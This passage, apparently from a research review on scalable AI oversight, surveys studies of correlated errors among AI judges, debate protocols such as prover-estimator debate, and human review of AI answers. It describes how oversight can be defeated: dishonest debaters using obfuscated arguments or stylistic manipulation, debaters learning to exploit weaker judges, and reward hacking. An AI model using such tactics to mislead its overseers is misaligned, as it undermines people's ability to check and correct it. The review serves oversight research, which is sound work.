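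Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they had nothing obvious in common. On the first leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. On the second, accuracy had a smaller association (1.4 points) than sharing a company (6.6) or an architecture (7.6).

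Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models' mistakes became more similar as accuracy increased.

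Both teams showed that this similarity distorts AI judging. In Kim and colleagues' data, a judge that marked other models against its own answers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored ten points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the test. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy warranted. Excluding a judge's own answers prevents it from favouring itself but does not remove this bias.

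Shared difficulty explains only part of why models make the same mistakes. Better models may have only the hardest or most misleading questions left to get wrong, which would make their errors overlap without any deeper similarity. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more directly on 18 models from six families. For each pair, the study measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other models failed it, then estimated how often the pair would both fail if their errors were independent at that level of difficulty. It made a similar allowance for tempting wrong options. Significant excess overlap remained, and judges were more likely to endorse wrong answers from models with which they had more of it. The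 cause of the overlap doesn't change how many errors get past two checkers, but it does affect whether using a different model would help.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) provides weak evidence against convergence. It compared the failures of 12 models on commonsense questions and found the greatest overlap among weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. However, it measured overlap by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number at least one failed, and this score rises with the error rate even when failures are independent. Two models with independent failures would score 0.67 if each failed 80% of questions and 0.05 if each failed 10%.

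Convergence also doesn't necessarily make pairs of checkers less safe overall. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, if better models halved both rates, the correlation would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.69, almost the highest value possible, before false agreement returned to 2.5%. Fewer errors get past both checkers, but the weaker checker misses a growing share of the better one's errors.

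### Two kinds of judge with the same blind spots

If the errors came from the way a language model writes out its reasoning, a judge that writes no text should make different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two such judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which are "decision models" that return only a probability for each permitted answer. It compared them with three ordinary AI judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made about essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

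The researchers took the 84 graded-scale errors about which Jev was most confident and checked the other three judges' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to comparable items. For the Decider's most confident errors, the actual rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated most of these errors.

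Some of the "errors" are debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, and the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The training data may also overlap, since the code for training the Decider uses an OpenAI model to label some of its examples. But the practical result does not depend on the cause. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade, in which a decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to one of the three ordinary judges. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, the cascade was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. It usually saved money, since the ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision model.

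### Finding shared errors without ground truth

All these measurements rely on known answers, which an overseer usually lacks. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some false agreement without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask two models about each claim separately. For example, one claim is that 61 is less than 72, and its opposite is that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, even if the overseer doesn't know which. If both models accept both claims, they share an error.

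Suppose two models each judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. False agreement is then 10%. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so both contradict themselves. These six pairs prove that false agreement is at least 6%, a minimum that Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so they don't count toward the floor. If both models accept only the false claim, their answers look exactly like correct agreement.

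The method works best on models that contradict themselves. A model that answers consistently can have a floor near zero and still be wrong often. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement in their yes-or-no answers. Much of that came from a tendency to say yes, and correcting for it lowered the range to 30% to 78%.

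They also tested linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, false agreement was 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for the corrected answers, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The part expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Disagreement between two probes exposed about two fifths of the more accurate one's errors.

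### Why a different model family helps so little

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing the second checker from another developer, as is often advised, lowered the correlation between errors but barely changed the rate of false agreement. The correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. False agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

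Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. The table leaves out these two models and splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula.

| Probe and pairing | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
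| Mass-mean, different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Pairing models from different families affects only the correlation term, which makes up about half of the total, and reduces it by about one percentage point at most. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they share a family. The one-point gain with the mass-mean probe was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

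Results for commercial models are similar. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taking the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.9 effective votes, slightly fewer than the 2.1 expected from a typical set of seven of the nine judges. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and a new family added more to its panel than a new prompt did.

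### Remedies that remain

An overseer can choose checkers by how their errors or outputs differ, since brand is a poor guide. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this without needing correct answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, after subtracting the effects of length and of which characters they contain. Responses that compress well together share wording or structure. Pairs with less in common by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest. Five-model panels chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for panels of equally accurate models. Requiring four of the five models to agree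 removed the advantage, because the diverse panels then left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on the questions they did answer.

Chen's results support the condition that the models be equally accurate. When models were of similar quality, a mixed panel of three beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average, but mixing models of unequal quality usually made performance worse.

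Kuai and colleagues instead kept the whole panel but gave less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of the other judges or of the model under review. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority. The result is compatible with Kohli's finding that reweighting helps little, because Kohli's judges were labelling sentences, so there was no reviewed model whose mistakes they might share. But estimating the weights requires questions with known answers.

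Disagreement between models is a more useful signal than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test system that accepted a translation with a silent error. The developers found the error only because they tried a second, cheaper model, which behaved differently on that unit. Two different outputs can both be acceptable, so the recommended next step is a stronger check, such as running tests. A second model can also help without producing an answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first one's answer. On three benchmarks, this measure identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty.

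When both checkers agreed on a claim, Gorbett and colleagues ranked it by how close either probe had come to rejecting it. In the top tenth of the ranking, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims, so a human reviewer with limited time would find more than twice as many errors there as in a random sample of the same size. A more accurate probe was better at finding the errors that weaker probes shared than a detector trained specifically to spot them. Making at least one checker more accurate is probably the most dependable remedy, because the two can't both be wrong more often than the better one is.

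### What fixed claims leave out

Most of these studies use questions with a short list of permitted answers. This makes errors easier to count, but it also makes it rare for every model to fail, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess correctly. Chen tested this by asking the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the options. With the options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model got the same ten questions (12.7%) wrong. Five AI judges graded the free-text answers and may share errors too, but a change this large suggests that multiple-choice tests understate how often a whole group of models fails together.

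Models also share errors when they estimate numbers, where there are no options to guess from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. On four datasets, the errors of single estimates from two different models had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.60. By the formula for effective votes, averaging any number of such models would be no more accurate than averaging 1.7 to 2.7 independent estimates.

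These measures are harder to apply to reviews of a report or a large code change. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in such work, so a flaw that both reviewers miss is not counted, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *r* can be measured only for errors that someone planted or later discovered. The consistency floor has no obvious use there either, because most pieces of work have no opposite such that exactly one of the two is right.

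The two models in Gorbett and colleagues' tests also judged each claim separately, and the claims came from existing datasets. A reviewer of AI work normally reads what another model wrote, often with its reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues expect errors may be more correlated in that setting. A well-argued mistake could persuade a reviewer that would have reached the right answer alone. But spotting a flaw in a finished argument can be easier than producing a correct one, so the reviewer might also catch mistakes it would have made itself.

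## Debate between AI systems before a judge

A reviewer may miss a mistake because it has no reason to look for one. In the standard form of debate, a second AI system wins only if the judge rejects the first system's answer, so it has a reason to search for flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about a large code change might go. The first system writes the change, and the second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. The second disputes one step of the trace, claiming that a software library called there doesn't behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the debate by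 checking which version is installed, without having to understand the whole change, and both systems are rewarded or penalised according to the result.

The method assumes that an honest debater has an advantage in persuading the judge. An honest debater should be able to answer any challenge with facts that hold, while a dishonest one should eventually have to defend a false claim that is small enough to check. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick computations could use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument.

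Most experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, but a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured four models' opinions on 145 moral and other contested questions before having them debate. The models persuaded a weaker AI judge more often when they argued for what they believed. This supports the idea that lying is harder than arguing sincerely, but the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not test whether the debater with the correct answer tends to win. Another model, comparing the arguments side by side, rated those that went against the debater's opinion as higher in quality.

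### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. At first, dishonest debaters won by evading questions and exploiting ambiguous wording. New rules dealt with both tactics. For example, debaters had to break their case into explicit claims, and an opponent could question a copy of a debater that didn't know which part of the argument was in dispute.

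The rules did not stop obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion. Only a few of the steps are flawed, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show the judge why.

The standard illustration uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but there is no known efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factors. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. If it challenges a range, the dishonest debater divides that range into smaller ones. If only one of 1,000 ranges contains a factor, a random challenge would expose the lie once in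 1,000 debates.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a plausible sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports its answer, then does the same with further sub-claims. After enough repetitions, it has probably assumed several substantial falsehoods and can easily use them to defend the wrong answer.

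An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one, because it too may be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. In one honest argument that the researchers partly wrote out, the judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence in a small claim to side with the honest debater. They concluded that debate can confirm an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to still hold despite a few flaws.

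Debaters could instead write out the entire argument in steps that a person can check, but according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written argument can be too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a different reply, in which the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover then chooses one sub-claim to examine further and bets on whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

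At that last step, the prover's reward is

reward = *a*(*v* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, and *v* is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. The prover's bet, *a*, is +1 for "*p* is too low", −1 for "*p* is too high" and 0 for "*p* is about right". The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to test whether the estimator's probabilities for the sub-claims fit its probability for the claim above them.

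Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side can identify which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which is enough to reject the conclusion. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for one of them, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both sides.

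An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every sub-question correctly and its argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has *ρ* = 4, because a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be overturned to change the result. An argument that fails if any one of ten steps fails has *ρ* = 10.

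Without the stability condition, an estimator could defeat a correct argument by making small errors on many sub-claims. The protocol rejects arguments that such errors could overturn, even correct ones, to avoid accepting false arguments. Its protection against a dishonest prover does not depend on stability. For any strategy in which the prover often lies, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average reward low.

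The guarantee for training is more demanding. Suppose the argument divides *d* times, each of the two conditions fails on at most *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, and training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover's strategy. The prover then answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly. With *ρ* = 4, five divisions and *ε* = 1%, the prover is over 95% accurate, but each condition can fail on at most about one question in 410,000.

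The theorem also does not provide a way to build the estimator in practice. The proof's procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers in advance, so training would have to find it instead. The limit on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim per round. The theorem covers average performance, not every question, and it assumes the human judge's rulings are correct, leaving systematic human error to future work. The 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier draft, which defined stability incorrectly.

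### The early experiments and their baseline

Experiments in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results by letting the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see. Non-expert judges in Khan's study reached up to 88% accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker AI judges, including on tasks with no hidden text, and found smaller and less consistent gains.

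The comparison also favoured debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in all three studies, judges did worse under consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted such a consultant would be right only 50% of the time, however much the consultant knew. If the consultant could choose which answer to argue for and knew the right one 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. Open consultancy allows that choice, although it can still reinforce a judge's confirmation bias.

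### People with prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed 121 factual claims about the disease, for example that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, who again argued for a randomly assigned side. It had access to reference sources, and judges could question it over three rounds. The study ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

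Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate, but under consultancy mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9% and sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The paper's text gives the 4.7-point difference as not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2), although a figure caption gives *p* < 0.01. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate.

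How debate compares with consultancy in the study depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges ended with the right answer in about 84% of sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If both rates held, a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would have brought judges to the same accuracy as debate. The rates might not hold, since a model's own mistakes could be more persuasive than falsehoods it is told to defend.

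Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also recorded what judges believed beforehand in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants answered a question about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then saw a debate or questioned a consultant and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each person judged only one case, so earlier cases could not influence their answers.

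Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (*p* = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group started well below chance, which left it more room to improve. Its final score was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that could easily be luck with groups of about 92 and 80 people. Another group saw a debate, then answered a related question on the same topic and scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Debate corrected many false beliefs in this study but did not make the judges reliable.

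Combining people's verdicts helped somewhat more. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it, and that of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the case afterwards added nothing. Confidence helped predict accuracy, as about a quarter of judgments were made with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were right.

### AI judges

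Carro and colleagues also gave the same debates to AI judges, and the results were much less consistent. The table shows the judges' accuracy when the researchers had not told them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
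| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |

The researchers also gave some judges a false general belief in their instructions. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The judges may have been following their instructions more than defending an opinion, so they are an imperfect stand-in for biased people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o judges were more accurate after debate when they had the demographic profiles and beliefs of real participants (up to 78.5%) than when they had none (69.8%).

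Elasky and colleagues changed both the debate and the baseline. In the debate, a proposer model solved a task and argued for its solution, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer did the same without a critic. The judge could see the whole task in both cases. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that software can check.

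The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
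|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

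In the three successful pairings, debate led judges to endorse wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often they rejected right ones. The critics in these pairings were better than the unaided judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Because a better critic and a judge that checked the criticism always occurred together, these five pairings cannot show whether both are necessary. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

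In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. Someone who wants a verdict on finished work could therefore use a single critique and skip the rebuttals.

### Debaters who exploit the judge's biases

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could win. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, one guilty and one innocent, and the judge had to name the culprit without reading the story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

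- Anchoring rearranged the argument so that information introduced early would dominate.
- Jargon added technical language without adding substance.
- The fallacy version relied on faulty reasoning that a judge might overlook, such as a false choice between two options.
- Verbosity made the case longer and added a supporting reason.

The manipulation helped the guilty suspect's accuser in some versions and the innocent suspect's accuser in others. The study used 68 dialogues based on four stories. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and recruited 400 participants. They excluded people who failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast, which left 369.

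The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated shifts were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average probably overstates the effect of an ordinary attempt at manipulation, because the researchers kept only dialogues that had already changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges.

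Noticing the manipulation may have helped judges. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who reason more carefully may be better at both tasks, so neither comparison shows that a warning or a checklist would work.

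Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, but 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder. Overall, judges were right only a little over 50% of the time. The task was deliberately difficult, because the innocent suspect in each story was the one earlier readers had most often believed guilty.

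### Why the results conflict

Debate can help or harm a judge depending on the judge's starting accuracy. Suppose it corrects 30% of a judge's wrong answers and makes 10% of the right ones wrong. A judge who starts at 41% accuracy will rise to about 55%, while one who starts at 85% will fall to 81%. This could explain much of the contrast between people and AI models in Carro and colleagues' results, where most of the AI judges knew the answer beforehand and the people did not. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse from nearly the same starting point, or why Gemma fell to the level of guessing.

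Debaters also need knowledge or skill that the judge lacks. Rahman and colleagues gave debaters reference sources, and the critics in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings were better than the judge at spotting errors. Carro and colleagues relied on Claude Opus 4.5 being generally more capable than the judges, but it may not have known more about questions that Gemini 3 Flash already got right 93% of the time.

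Another difference is whether debaters are assigned an answer to defend. If they are, a judge who is already right always hears a case for changing their mind. A critic who can agree with a correct solution gives the judge fewer misleading arguments. This probably helps explain why Elasky and colleagues found gains with AI judges even against a fairer baseline. Judges in their study could also test a criticism against the code or the puzzle, which the judges of the detective stories could not do.

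The studies also measure different things. Rahman and colleagues' headline figure of 10 points comes from comparing debate with a consultant that was wrong half the time, and judges gained only 6.9 points over their own initial answers. The 8.6-point figure in Liu and colleagues' study measures how far style moves a verdict within a debate, so debate could improve accuracy on average and still be open to manipulation.

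None of these experiments trained the debaters against the judge, although debate was originally meant for training AI systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training through debate led to less reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task well, than ordinary training on an AI judge's scores. Carro and colleagues report that debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics in another 2026 experiment, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

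### Resolving disagreements instead of debating

If judges struggle to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive, the models could try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the specific point that caused their disagreement, examine the evidence, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. The models stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker judge then read the exchange and gave the final answer.

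The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models had initially disagreed and one was right. GPT-4o worked with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, could answer only about 20% of the questions unaided.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
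| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. On average, it did not beat simply trusting the stronger model, although that requires knowing which model is stronger. The results differed widely between pairs of models. Judges reached 67.6% accuracy with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, slightly above the stronger model's own 64.9%, but only 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, well below the stronger model's 64.4%.

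The judge contributed very little. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions in every set, and in the reported tests the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepted it. The method therefore helps weak judges most. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups.

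Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the answer. A dishonest model could win over its partner during the discussion, and the judge would then see no objection. The experiment also left out questions the models agreed on from the start, so it did not test cases where both begin with the same wrong answer, which are the hardest errors for a pair of checkers to expose.

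## People reviewing AI answers with AI help

A person who reviews an AI's answer often already has a view on the question. They then see the answer, sometimes with AI advice on how to check it, do their own research and reach a verdict. Each step can move their belief towards the truth or away from it.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, starts when the reviewer sees the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Confirmation bias comes later, while the reviewer is researching the answer. A reviewer who already leans towards the AI's answer may look mainly for evidence that supports it, or read unclear evidence in its favour. They then become more confident in the answer even though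 they have hardly tested it.

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the AI, because a person who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI help. With help, they matched the AI's wrong diagnosis 93 times, but in 81 of those cases their diagnosis without help had been wrong too. Only the other 12 (0.2% of all diagnoses) went from right to wrong.

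### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues tracked how people's beliefs changed through all of these steps. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing only that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer. Everyone updated their probabilities, searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final judgement.

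In one example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The options differed in one verb, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Its top research suggestions were to look up the exact meaning of each verb.

Participants with this guidance got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. The guidance group did slightly worse among the first 67 participants, but the gap disappeared among the other 39, who had different instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

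The guidance was often poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked experts whether each suggestion would help a non-expert find the right answer. On average, the experts thought 39% of the suggestions would help, as would 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Following the unhelpful suggestions used up time that participants could have spent looking for the mistake.

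In the group without guidance, seeing GPT-4's answer multiplied the odds that participants gave to the correct option by about 1.5, and doing their own research multiplied them by a further 2.2. But when GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer also rose after the research, though by less than when it was right. Many participants took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One, who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

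The rise in people's confidence in wrong answers in this trial suggests a bias. Someone who weighs evidence correctly may become more confident in some wrong answers as they learn more, but their average confidence across many wrong answers should fall. However, the trial included only 12 wrong answers, and it did not randomly assign anyone to do the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. The available web pages may have misled people regardless of what GPT-4 said.

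A separate group of ten people worked without any AI and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the trial, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may bring both strong and weak reviewers closer to the AI's accuracy, but ten people are too few to establish this.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple kinds of help on two-choice questions, and that their null results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Expert reviewers, better guidance or a stronger method such as multi-turn debate might give different results.

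### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could chat with a language model answered questions better than either people or the model did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts for MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, they found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

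Reviewers could produce this pattern by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the reviewer knows the answer. Together they get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5% right, without the reviewer checking any of the model's answers. The advantage over the model alone disappears once a better model knows everything the reviewer knows.

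The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, which could by itself explain the link between length and error. Length and error were also not linked in the experiment's other task, where participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. Knowing some answers in advance would not have helped there, so the strategy can explain only part of the original gain.

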